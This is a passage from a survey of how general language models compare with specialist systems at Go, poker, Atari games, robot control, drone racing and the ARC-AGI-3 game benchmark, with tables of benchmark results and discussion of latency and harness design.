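The last column shows why a straight line is a poor forecast. The 65-point gain since February has a margin of error of nearly 300 points, so progress might have stopped or might be as fast as ever. Earlier progress was also uneven. No language model on the ladder released before November 2025 has a higher rating than GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, so the record stood still for two years and then rose by 320 points with one model. A developer could produce another such jump by training a general model heavily on chess. On the other hand, later improvements may be much harder than removing obvious blunders, and Stockfish is still getting stronger.

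### Go

Two recent papers test language models on individual Go moves and use KataGo, a very strong open-source Go program, as the judge. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026) introduces one such benchmark, KataGo-Bench-1K. To check that it measures playing strength, the researchers also had several models play one another. The models' scores on the benchmark correlated at 0.92 with their Elo ratings from these games. The benchmark can therefore rank language models, but this correlation doesn't indicate how far any of them is from KataGo.

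*Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) tests models on particular Go concepts. A stone in atari can be captured on the next move, and a player has sente when the opponent must respond to their moves. The researchers took positions from recorded games and had KataGo examine each candidate move separately, with 1,000 visits of search. They compared moves mainly by expected margin in points, because in a lopsided game even a serious mistake hardly changes the chance of winning. Such tests can show whether a model recognises an urgent threat, which the result of a whole game would not.

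### Poker among language models

Most poker research uses heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, in which two players each hold two private cards, share up to five cards on the table, and can bet any amount up to all their chips. One player must make a fixed bet, called the big blind, before the deal. Researchers measure results in big blinds won per 100 hands (bb/100). A strong professional wins about 5 bb/100 against their usual opponents.

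Luck can hide large differences in skill in short poker matches. *Implicit Strategic Optimization* (2026) reports matches of only 100 hands against Slumbot, the winner of the last annual computer poker competition. GPT-5 mini won 2.4 big blinds per hand (about 240 bb/100), while the larger GPT-5 lost. Results from so few hands are almost certainly noise.

Game Arena's 2026 contest was far larger. Google broadcast a knockout between the top eight models in early February, as Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, announced, but the full ranking rests on 20,000 hands between each pair of ten models. The organisers dealt every sequence of cards twice, with the players' seats swapped, so that both models had the same good and bad hands. Each model could see the previous hands of a 100-hand session, including its opponent's cards, and could adapt to the opponent. The table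 compares some of the poker results with the same models' chess ratings, on a scale where the weakest chess player, DeepSeek V3.2, has zero:

| Model | Chess rating | Poker, bb/100 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1325 | −15.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1297 | +5.5 |
| o3 | 1009 | +29.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | +46.6 |
| Grok 4 | 773 | +27.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | −94.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | +17.6 |

The best chess player lost money at poker, while Claude Opus 4.5 made a profit despite being poor at chess. Gemini 3 Pro was too cautious. It folded its big blind to 44% of raises, compared with 8% for GPT-5.2. Aggression alone doesn't explain the results, because GPT-5 mini raised with 98% of its opening hands and finished last. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues suspect that decisions later in the hand account for much of the difference.

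These numbers depend on the opponents. GPT-5.2's 46.6 bb/100 is nine times a professional's usual profit because some of the other models played very badly. Grok 4 came third overall but won only three of its nine matches, and much of its total came from large wins over weak players.

### Poker against equilibrium programs

A poker player must be hard to predict. In rock-paper-scissors, anyone who plays rock too often will lose to an opponent who notices, while someone who picks among the three options at random, with equal probability, can't lose on average. Such a strategy is part of a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by being the only one to change strategy. In two-player poker, an equilibrium strategy at least breaks even on average over both seats. It involves betting with some weak hands as well as strong ones, in the right proportions.

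Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's Pluribus, which beat professionals at six-player hold'em in 2019, learned such proportions through counterfactual regret minimisation. The program plays against copies of itself and, after each hand, calculates how much better or worse every other action would have done. The running total of these differences is the action's regret, and the program chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets. If raising has a regret of 30, calling 10 and folding −20, it raises 75% of the time, calls 25% and never folds. As the copies adapt to one another, the regret of an action that opponents have learned to punish falls, and the program chooses it less often. The average strategy over all rounds approaches an equilibrium in two-player games. This isn't guaranteed with six players, but the method worked well in practice. Training took eight days on one 64-core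 server and produced a rough strategy for the whole game. During play, Pluribus improved on this strategy by searching a few moves ahead. It assumed that each opponent might switch among four styles of play beyond that point, which prevented it from settling on a plan that worked against only one style.

Libratus, an earlier two-player program by Brown and Sandholm, needed over 15 million processor-core hours, as Li, Wang and Huang (2026), in *PokerSkill*, report. A more recent program, GTO Wizard AI, combines equilibrium methods with a neural network and beat Slumbot by 19.4 bb/100 over 150,000 hands. In the *GTO Wizard Benchmark* of Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), language models each played 5,000 hands against it without tools or memory of earlier hands. A statistical correction removed much of the luck and made each hand about as informative as ten ordinary ones. The table adds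 Slumbot's result and a later one for GPT-5.5 from Li's team:

| Player | Result against GTO Wizard AI, bb/100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra high effort | −13.2 ± 2.5 |
| GPT-5.3, extra high effort | −16.0 ± 3.0 |
| Slumbot | −19.4 ± 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 ± 8.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 ± 4.5 |
| Grok 4 | −60.0 ± 15.1 |
| Always folding when facing a bet | −64.6 ± 3.3 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 ± 25.6 |
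| Random actions | −284.9 ± 30.0 |

GPT-5.5 has the best poker result of any unaided language model here, though it is weaker at chess than GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. The best models lose about as much as Slumbot, a specialist that won the 2018 competition, does to the same opponent. They might not draw with Slumbot, because two players can lose equally to a third for different reasons. Models have improved rapidly since GPT-4, but their losses are still large compared with a professional's usual 5 bb/100. Grok 4, which did well against other language models, did little better than a player who folds to every bet.

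Some of the losses come from misreading the cards. GPT-5.3 got its own hand wrong about 2% of the time, usually by confusing cards of the same suit with cards of different suits. Claude Opus 4.6 once held a four, with two more on the table, and described its hand as a king and queen with no pair. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* reports similar factual errors. It also reports that models tend to rely on rules of thumb and to take actions that contradict their own reasoning.

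Models are also predictable. Provost and colleagues found that when an opponent opened with a raise, GPT-5.3 raised again only with its very best hands, so a second raise revealed that it held one of them. The benchmark doesn't fully penalise this, because GTO Wizard AI plays the same strategy against everyone. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who always chooses rock breaks even against a fixed equilibrium strategy. Language models would probably lose more than the table shows against an opponent who studied their habits.

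Li's team reduced the losses without further training. Their PokerSkill harness identifies the cards and the betting situation, rules out poor actions, and gives the model a few relevant pieces of advice written by experienced players. GPT-5.5 then lost 5.7 ± 2.1 bb/100 instead of 13.2, and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 8.0 instead of 20.4. Li and colleagues call this expert-level play without solvers, the programs that compute equilibrium strategies. That is generous, because the players who wrote the advice had learned from solvers, and their rules also narrowed the model's choices. Still, the result suggests that the models had trouble applying their knowledge of poker to a particular hand.

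Training on a solver's decisions can also help. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) uses over 250 million decision points from two-player hands to teach language models to copy the solver's choices and explain them. The distance between the models' action probabilities and the solver's fell from 0.211 to 0.100. For comparison, a model that bets 60% of the time and checks 40% is 0.2 away from a solver that does each half the time. This distance doesn't translate directly into winnings, because a small error in a large pot can cost more than a big error in a small one.

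## General models at Atari games and robot control

In an Atari game, the ball keeps falling while the program computes its next action, whereas a chess position stays the same until someone moves. A task's control rate is the number of commands it needs per second, measured in hertz (Hz), and latency is the delay between an observation and the response to it. Large language models usually take seconds to respond, so their results in video games and robotics depend heavily on how a test handles that delay.

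### Control rates and response times

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a set of experiments published by Anthropic, estimates that controlling a legged robot's joints in real time takes about 83 commands a second, or one every 12 milliseconds. Without written reasoning, the language models used in the experiments responded once every 2.5 to 5 seconds, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. With high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 typically took 15 to 60 seconds per turn and sometimes three minutes.

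A weight balanced on top of a pole illustrates why the rate matters. If the pole starts at rest with a small lean θ₀ and nothing corrects it, its lean after t seconds is approximately

θ(t) = θ₀ · cosh(t√(g/h))

where g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 m/s²) and h is the height of the weight. With a one-metre pole and a starting lean of 1°, the lean after 12 milliseconds is 1.0007°, which a tiny push can correct. After a quarter of a second it is 1.3°, and after a full second 11°. By the time a language model responds, at 2.5 seconds, the pole is on the floor.

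Video games can be almost as demanding. In Assault, an Atari shooter, an enemy projectile can hit the player a fifth of a second after it appears.

Much of the delay comes from running a large network once for every token, which is why Gato's developers kept the model small. Sending camera images to a shared server and waiting in its queue adds to the delay.

Slow responses were already a problem in *Atari-GPT* (Waytowich, White and colleagues, 2024), where models needed two to seven seconds per move. They played better than random but worse than people and reinforcement-learning agents. *VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) had models play ten games from the 1990s in real time, and added an easier version that pauses while the model computes. The best model completed 0.48% of the real-time benchmark and only 1.6% of the paused one, so it had serious problems besides speed.

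Most tests now pause the task while the model responds. Berman and colleagues paused balancing and walking tasks to estimate what models could do if they responded faster, and they expect response times to keep falling. A result from a paused test is an upper limit on what the same model could do today in real time. The difference can be large, as it was for GPT-5.6 Sol in the test Luo and colleagues reported.

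Developers can also work around the delay without pausing the environment. A model can send several actions in one reply, although it won't see their effects until later. It can also write a program that controls the robot at full speed, or give instructions to a smaller, faster policy. In the last two cases, the language model no longer responds to every change itself, so the result partly measures the program or the policy.

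### Atari games with the clock stopped

*AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested general models on 20 Atari games, pausing the game while waiting for each reply. Each run covers 30 seconds of game time at 10 actions a second. If the game ends early, it restarts immediately, so a model that dies often still gets all 300 actions. At each turn, the model receives written instructions, the current screen, its last three turns, and the last three in which the score changed or it lost a life. It writes a short thought, then lists one to ten actions. Every model played each game ten times.

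Fu and colleagues compared the general models with agents that other developers had trained by reinforcement learning, one network per game. These agents were available for 16 of the 20 games and ranked first on 14. Their average rank was 1.19, so they came second on one of the remaining games and third on the other. Among the general models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 had the best average ranks.

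The pauses favoured the language models, since a small game-playing network doesn't need them, but the choice of games probably favoured the specialists. Fu and colleagues wanted to test the perception of motion, so they left out board games, card games, and games where points are rare or the scoring is hard to work out. That excludes the kind of game DeepMind built Agent57 for. The comparison is therefore most informative about fast reactions, where a specialist should do best.

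The general models played weakly, judging by their raw scores in 30-second windows. Gemini 3.1 Pro, at low reasoning effort, averaged 4.5 points at Breakout. The lowest-value bricks are worth one point each, so it removed no more than four or five in a typical window. At Fishing Derby, where the score is the player's catch minus the opponent's, it averaged −8.4. At the shooter Air Raid it averaged 225 ± 24, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much weaker model in general, averaged 255 ± 45. These scores can't be compared with those of MuZero or Agent57, which are for full games.

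To find out what was going wrong, Fu and colleagues wrote questions about recorded play in ten of the games. Perception questions ask what is on the screen and where, for example how many yellow fish are visible. Motion questions show several frames and ask which way something is moving, and decision questions ask for the next action. The table shows the share of correct answers for some of the models:

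| Model and reasoning effort | Perception | Motion | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning on | 85% | 47% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 100% | 69% | 82% |
| GPT-5.4, low | 91% | 74% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, high | 65% | 72% | 67% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high (answered questions only) | 88% | 93% | 98% |

The models that played the games answered between 47% and 74% of the motion questions correctly, compared with 61% to 100% of the perception questions. Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception and had more trouble seeing objects than judging their motion. Some motion questions offer only "left" and "right", so a model can get half of those right by guessing.

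Mistakes during play followed a similar pattern. Fu and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to review 300 turns by three models, and it found a clear error in 106 of them. Misjudged motion or trajectories accounted for 39% of these errors, poor decisions or control for 25%, misjudged positions for 18% and failure to recognise objects for 14%. In one Breakout turn, Gemini 3.1 Pro described a ball moving down and to the left as moving down and to the right, then moved the paddle right five times. GPT-5.6 Sol can also misread a screen, so these percentages are approximate.

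More reasoning didn't reliably improve scores. In a separate sample of 100 failed turns by GPT-5.4, 66 began with a misreading of the game and only 15 with a bad plan based on a correct reading. About 70% of the misreadings led to a wrong action. Extra reasoning can improve a plan, but it is less useful when the model has misread the game, for example by mistaking the direction of the ball.

Past screens also caused confusion. Fu and colleagues reran 28 turns in which a model had probably misjudged a position. The model made a positional error in 11 cases with the full history, but in only 3 with just the current screen. Deleting the history would create a new problem, though, because a single screen cannot show which way something is moving.

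AtariBench has no game scores for GPT-5.6 Sol, the GPT-6 models, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2, so it doesn't show how well the newest models play. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 93% on the motion questions, which suggests that the main weakness is much smaller in later models. Its play may not have improved as much, because answering a question about a few selected frames is easier than tracking a game through a hundred turns.

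The two kinds of player also differ in cost and speed. Gemini 3.1 Pro needed about 140 replies for each 30-second run, or roughly one for every two actions, at a cost of $2.61. If each reply took 5 to 15 seconds, each run would take 12 to 35 minutes. A game-specific network can play at full speed on an ordinary computer.

### Four ways to connect a language model to a robot

Controlling a robot involves problems that Atari games don't have, such as depth, balance and many joints that affect one another. Berman and colleagues gave language models control of several simulated robots, including a four-legged Unitree Go2 with 12 joints, a Unitree G1 humanoid with 29, and a robot arm with a fixed base. The way the models controlled the robots affected the results as much as the choice of model did.

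The first method was direct control. In the simplest tasks and with the legged robots, the model chose forces or torques at each step while the simulator waited. At best, a model could keep the Go2 balanced. Claude Opus 4.6 did this but couldn't make the robot stand up. With the arm, the model chose each small movement of the hand, based on camera images and force-sensor readings. This simulation didn't pause, because the arm can't fall over. The tasks came from LIBERO, a set of simulated household jobs such as putting a plate on a stove. Claude Mythos Preview did best, completing 5.5% of its attempts, and several models completed none. Newer models reached and grasped the right object more often but usually failed at a later stage.

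Much of the difficulty was in locating objects in space. Berman and colleagues let the models move a cursor over the gripper camera's image to find out which object was under it and how far away that object was. This raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32% on a subset of ten tasks. Coloured depth maps, which contain similar information about the whole scene, made little difference.

In the second method, the model wrote a controller, a Python program that reads the robot's sensors and sets its motors. The program runs without waiting for the model, which removes the latency problem. Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview wrote controllers that balanced the Go2 for nearly two seconds, which Berman and colleagues consider long enough to demonstrate stable balance. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 did about as well, although both were far worse at direct control. Most models needed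 several attempts, with the robot reset after each one.

The third method was to have the language model train a policy by reinforcement learning. It designed the reward, the network and the training schedule, and had up to four hours with a graphics card for the legged robots. In the simple control tasks, nearly every model did worse this way than by writing a controller. An exception was a pinball-like game that none of the models had seen, for which GPT-5.4 consistently trained a competent policy. The stronger models also trained policies that got the Go2 to its feet fairly well, but none got the humanoid to stand up. Rewards are difficult to design, and a mistake may show up only after a long training run.

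The fourth method gave the model a policy that others had already trained. On the Go2, this policy controlled the legs, and the language model set only the speed and direction. Berman and colleagues scored the models on 11 navigation tasks, from finding a table marked with an X to crossing a maze. Mythos Preview averaged 54 out of 100 and Opus 4.6 about 40. The models struggled most with keeping track of the robot's location, and a text reading of its compass direction helped every model.

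Tests with a real Go2 produced similar failures. No model completed a loop around the office corridors. Grok 4.1 Fast, told to find the table with the X, saw its reflection in a glass door and charged at the door, so the researchers had to stop the robot.

For the arm, the ready-made policy was MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model that turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. MolmoAct proposed each movement, and the language model could accept, change or replace it. Every language model did far better with MolmoAct than when it controlled the arm directly. But on the 40 standard LIBERO tasks, which MolmoAct does well, every combination performed substantially worse than MolmoAct alone. Mythos Preview was a worse supervisor than the older Opus 4.5 and 4.6 because it overrode good suggestions too often.

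Berman and colleagues also made three new tasks in scenes from the benchmark. MolmoAct completed none of them by itself. The arm sometimes succeeded with Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro supervising, and Mythos Preview solved a significant share.

A made-up example can account for both findings. Suppose a supervisor takes over in 20% of the attempts that the VLA would have completed and in 50% of those it would have failed. After taking over, it succeeds one time in ten. If the VLA alone succeeds 90% of the time, the combined success rate is

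0.9 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1 ≈ 0.74

so supervision costs 16 percentage points. If the VLA alone always fails, the same supervisor raises the success rate from 0 to 5%. A general model that is poor at moving an arm is therefore most useful where the specialist fails, provided it can tell when that is happening.

### The models of autumn 2026

These results were out of date within months. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and users soon found that it could control robot arms directly by specifying where the gripper should go. Williams (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that the model briefly led RoboDojo, a robot-control benchmark, ahead of dedicated models such as π0.5 and MolmoAct2, a successor to MolmoAct. Astra still paused for seconds between movements. A Yale researcher told Williams that it was "not very useful" yet,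 though it had shocked people in the field.

GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November and did considerably better. The robotics company XDOF has two-armed robots attempt 16 physical tasks, with 30 trials of each. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the new model's average success rate as 41.2%, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. The new model could tie a knot, and it could unfold a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier trials. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) lists scores of 79 for GPT-6.2 Astra, 78 for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol and 75 for Claude Fable 5.2 on a separate benchmark with robot arms.

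The same company tested language models on a simulated G1, the humanoid that no model could get to stand up in Anthropic's experiments. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes ten tasks, including playing a tune on a toy piano, loading a dishwasher and watering plants. The models worked as coding agents, writing and running programs to control the robot. For each task, they had five practice episodes, from which they could keep only the notes and code they wrote, and then attempted ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

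Artificial Analysis calls this direct control of the humanoid, but a ready-made controller probably handled walking and balance, while the model's code directed where the robot went and what its hands did. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode. If models of such different ability had each needed to solve balance for 29 joints, some of them should have failed. The score of 61 is therefore good evidence of planning and of some skill with the hands, but poor evidence that a language model can control a humanoid's legs.

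The results also varied greatly by task. GPT-6.2 Astra had perfect scores on the piano and abacus tasks and on fitting a part onto a moving cart. These three tasks and navigation accounted for 40 of its 61 successes. On the other six tasks, it succeeded in only 21 of 60 episodes. All the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

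*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, combines several benchmarks into one index. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 rank first and second, ahead of every dedicated robot model. As with Elo ratings, a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds, in this case of scoring higher on the same benchmark. GPT-6.2 Astra has 2051 points, about 800 more than π0, a dedicated model from 2024, so its odds of outscoring π0 are about 100 to 1. This doesn't mean that it completes a hundred times as many tasks. On the hardest real-robot tasks in one benchmark, the best language model succeeds in about one in ten attempts. Including failed attempts, each completed task takes 30 minutes and costs $115.

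The reason for the sudden improvement is uncertain. Across 21 language models, those that are better at programming usually rank higher at robotics, which makes sense if they control the robot by writing code. But GPT-6.2 Astra scores 382 points higher at robotics than its programming scores predict, and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 190 points higher. Playground believes that the companies trained these models specifically for robot use. The public results can't confirm this, and better spatial reasoning is another possible cause, since GPT-6 Astra was also unusually good at building 3D models. If Playground is right, the improvement shows that a general model can learn robotics when trained for it, but is weaker evidence on whether general training is enough.

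Developers disagree about how much specialised software a robot still needs. In a common three-layer design, a language model makes the plan, a vision-language-action model (VLA) turns each step into commands, and a fast controller moves the body. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) removes the VLA. Instead, the language model calls ready-made skills, such as walking to a place, picking up an object or opening a drawer, and is told whether each one worked. With GPT Astra as the planner, a real G1 robot cleaned up a kitchen it had never been in and fetched medicine from a place it remembered. These were demonstrations with no reported success rate, and the robot still relied on fast, specialised motor skills.

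*Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports a small test by the data company Toloka in which GPT-6 Astra succeeded in only 25% of attempts when it chose from a list of predefined movements described in text. When it controlled a two-armed robot from camera images, it succeeded in 90% of attempts at a harder task, compared with 30% for conventional control software. Both the quality of the movements and what the model can see while using them evidently matter. Each episode cost about $5, and Toropov had to adjust the set-up to allow for the model's slow responses.

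### Are robot models generalists?

The dedicated models that GPT-6.2 Astra overtook are also fairly general. The first vision-language-action model (VLA) was Google's RT-2, from 2023. According to Williams, its developers took a language model that could process images and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations, until it could output the position and rotation of a gripper as numbers. The largest version had 55 billion weights, ran on four AI chips outside the robot, and produced only one to three commands a second.

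Newer VLAs avoid this delay by using smaller networks and predicting a series of movements at once. The first version of Gemini Robotics, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, runs a compact model based on Gemini in a data centre and a small network on the robot. The delay from camera image to movement is about a quarter of a second, but the robot still receives 50 commands a second because each prediction contains many movements. It can't react to a surprise until the next prediction arrives, which is usually soon enough for folding cloth or packing a box.

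Most VLAs are broad specialists by the definitions used here, like RoboCat. One network may fold shirts, clear tables and open drawers, but its purpose is to move a robot. A VLA that keeps the language skills of the model it came from is harder to classify, as is a language model fine-tuned on chess.

VLAs may also be less broad in practice than a list of their tasks suggests. MolmoAct handled LIBERO's 40 tasks well but failed completely at the three new ones, even in familiar scenes. The roboticist interviewed in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* says that to teach a robot a new skill, a person steers it through the task hundreds of times and the developers train a model on the recordings. Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0, got robots to insert a key and spread peanut butter with cameras alone and more demonstrations, though he had expected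 both tasks to require a sense of touch.

Developers often give up breadth to get the best performance on a difficult task. DeepMind made specialists from its broad 2025 Gemini Robotics model by fine-tuning a separate copy for each long task, such as folding an origami fox, on 2,000 to 5,000 demonstrations.

Comparisons with policies trained for one task suggest that starting from a pretrained general model helps most when demonstrations are scarce. In 2024, Physical Intelligence fine-tuned π0 to put a plastic container into a microwave. With five hours of demonstrations, it did about as well as policies trained from scratch on that task alone, but with one hour it did clearly better. In another 2024 study, the open model OpenVLA beat Diffusion Policy, a method that starts from scratch, by 20.4% on average after both had trained on the same new tasks. OpenVLA's advantage came from scenes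 with several objects, where the instruction determined which one to move. On narrow tasks with a single instruction, Diffusion Policy was as good or better.

RoboCat's results with blocks fit this pattern, since it did about as well as a specialist trained only to stack. A single-task policy can match a much broader one when it has plenty of data for its narrow task. Broad training helps more when the task varies or data is hard to collect, as it usually is in robotics.

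The fully general models GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 now complete more robot tasks than dedicated models on benchmarks that tolerate long pauses. Researchers disagree about whether such models could replace VLAs entirely. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich told Williams that a single large model could plausibly handle both reasoning and movement. Zeyu Shen of Princeton doubted it, because Astra reacts too slowly to sudden changes and is too large to run on board, so a robot would still need a small local model in case its connection failed.

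Faster chips and more efficient networks will shorten the delay, and a large model can be used to train a small one. Shen's point about the connection would still apply, because a robot that depends on a distant server can lose contact at any moment. This may be acceptable for slow work with a fixed arm, which can stop if that happens, but a walking robot or a flying drone can't simply stop.

### Swift and the limits of speed

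Swift, a drone-racing system from the University of Zurich described in *Nature* in 2023, has almost no time to compute each action. The drone flies a 75-metre lap through seven gates and does all its computing on board. One part of the system tracks the drone's position and finds the gates in the camera image. A second part, the control policy, uses these estimates to set the drone's thrust and rate of rotation. The policy is a network with two hidden layers of 128 units each, or roughly 20,000 weights, far fewer than even Gato has.

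The developers trained the policy by reinforcement learning in a simulator, with rewards for progress towards the next gate and for keeping the gate in view, and a penalty for crashing. Training took 100 million steps, or about 50 minutes on one workstation. A simulator never matches a real drone exactly, so they also recorded real flights, measured how far the drone's motion and position estimates departed from the simulation, and continued training with those errors added to the simulator.

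The drone-racing system Swift raced three human champions, one of them a former world champion, and won 15 of 25 races. It also flew the fastest race, half a second ahead of the best human time. Its delay between sensing and acting was about 40 milliseconds, compared with 220 for expert pilots. At 20 metres a second, a drone covers less than a metre in 40 milliseconds, but 50 metres, or two thirds of the lap, in the 2.5 seconds that a fast language model takes to reply.

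Most of Swift's ten losses involved a collision with a gate or with the other drone. The human pilots handled unexpected events better and could keep flying after a crash if their drone still worked. Swift's policy was trained on only one track, so a new course would need a new training run, and its gate detection relied on the surroundings looking much as they had in training.

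## Games no system was trained for

Having to retrain Swift for each course limits how quickly it can learn something new, though it doesn't make it a worse racer. *On the Measure of Intelligence*, a 2019 paper by the AI researcher François Chollet, argues that "intelligence" should refer to how efficiently a system acquires skills, and that high skill at one task doesn't prove intelligence. A program can play superhuman Go and have very little intelligence in this sense, because it needed an enormous amount of practice.

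A specialist can't be tested on learning speed until someone trains it. AlphaZero's chess network couldn't even take another game's screen as input. A general method could learn during the test. A language model can start playing immediately, though it may do badly.

### 135 games without instructions

Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which released a test of this kind in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do, what the shapes are or how to win.

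Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later levels combine the rules the player has discovered so far. The designers left out words, numbers and recognisable pictures, so players have to rely on basic ideas, such as that objects persist and can block one another. They also rejected any game in which a player pressing random keys could get past a level after the first within a million steps.

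The foundation has published 25 of the games. It uses 55 hidden games to test commercial models and another 55 for a contest. It made the hidden games harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them.

To set a human standard, the ARC Prize Foundation paid 486 members of the public to play candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game, with one attempt each, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each one, not that a typical person could solve them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the public games, of which 145 (42%) reached the end. Completion ranged from all ten players on the easiest game to 2 of 14 on the hardest.

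The score depends on how many actions a player needs as well as on how many levels they complete. For each level, the baseline h is the number of actions taken by the median player among those who completed it. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, a model that completes the level in a actions scores

level score = (h/a)²

up to a maximum of 115%. Reasoning between moves doesn't count as an action. Level 2 has twice the weight of level 1, level 3 has three times the weight, and so on. In a six-level game the weights add up to 21, so a model that passes only the first level, using twice as many actions as the baseline, scores 0.25 × 1/21, or about 1.2%. A model that finishes every level at the same pace scores 25%.

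### From below 1% to 100%

Every leading model scored below 1% in spring 2026, which means it failed at almost everything. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. These scores use the median baseline. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that at launch the foundation compared models with the second-best human player, and the top score was 0.37%.

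Two slightly newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, did no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays of their games. Most often, the models noticed what a key did without working out what it was for. In one game, Opus 4.7 had learned by its sixth step that one key turned a container and another dipped it in paint, but it never realised that it had to turn the container and then dip it to copy a target pattern. Both models also mistook new games for familiar ones, such as Tetris, Sokoban and Breakout, and wasted moves testing the wrong rules. Passing a level didn't always mean a model understood it. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of another game in 37 actions with a false idea of what clicking did, then got stuck on the second level, where the mistake mattered.

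Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose in July, to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI objected to the harness, which, The Decoder reported, discarded Sol's reasoning after every action. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Sol kept its reasoning and solved all six levels of the paint game. No model on the official leaderboard had passed the first level.

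When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, the foundation tested it both ways on the 55 hidden games for commercial models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

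The standard harness discards the model's hidden reasoning after each move, so the model carries forward only the notes it writes in its visible replies. The provider's harness uses OpenAI's features to preserve the hidden reasoning and compress the conversation when it gets too long. With that harness, extra reasoning effort made little difference. With the standard harness, low reasoning effort did worse than none, possibly because a model without hidden reasoning puts more of its thinking into its visible replies, which are kept.

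ARC Prize argues that a truly general AI should manage with the standard harness, which also allows fair comparison between companies. For comparison with people, the provider's harness is fairer, since the human players could remember their own thoughts between moves. It also contains no advice about the games, unlike a harness that researchers at Duke University built with a few public games in mind. The Duke harness raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game but left it at 0% in another. Most of the gap between Astra's two scores therefore seems to come from memory, not from an inability to discover rules.

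With the provider's harness and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline excludes everyone who failed the level, so it is a higher standard than the median of all players. But Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while the foundation paid people about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

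Several later models have matched this result. On ARC Prize's *Results* page, GPT-6.2 has 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.7%. The page doesn't separate the two harnesses, but Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra got its 100% with the provider's harness. Other recent models score much lower, including Grok 4.7 at 10.1% and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small at 2.6%. Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on the previous test, ARC-AGI-2, which uses static puzzles instead of games.

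### Notation and programs

Astra devised a compact notation for its notes as it played. In a game with coloured mechanisms of adjustable length, it recorded a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 stand for colours. Other notes listed the coordinates of each control, or the player's position, direction and whether it was carrying anything. Such notes are especially useful with the standard harness, where they are the model's only memory. Opus 5 wrote such notes before Astra did. In July, The Decoder reported that the model had translated games into algebra and worked out equations for reflections.

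Astra also wrote planners and search programs, but in a third set-up, called PRO-LONG, where it could run code. In a maze with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a program to find routes. It then added programs to handle combat, predict the patrols, and check its predictions against what happened on the screen. Astra had built a small specialist system for a game whose rules it had only just discovered. These programs did not contribute to the scores above, and the human players had no such tools.

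### How much experience each system needed

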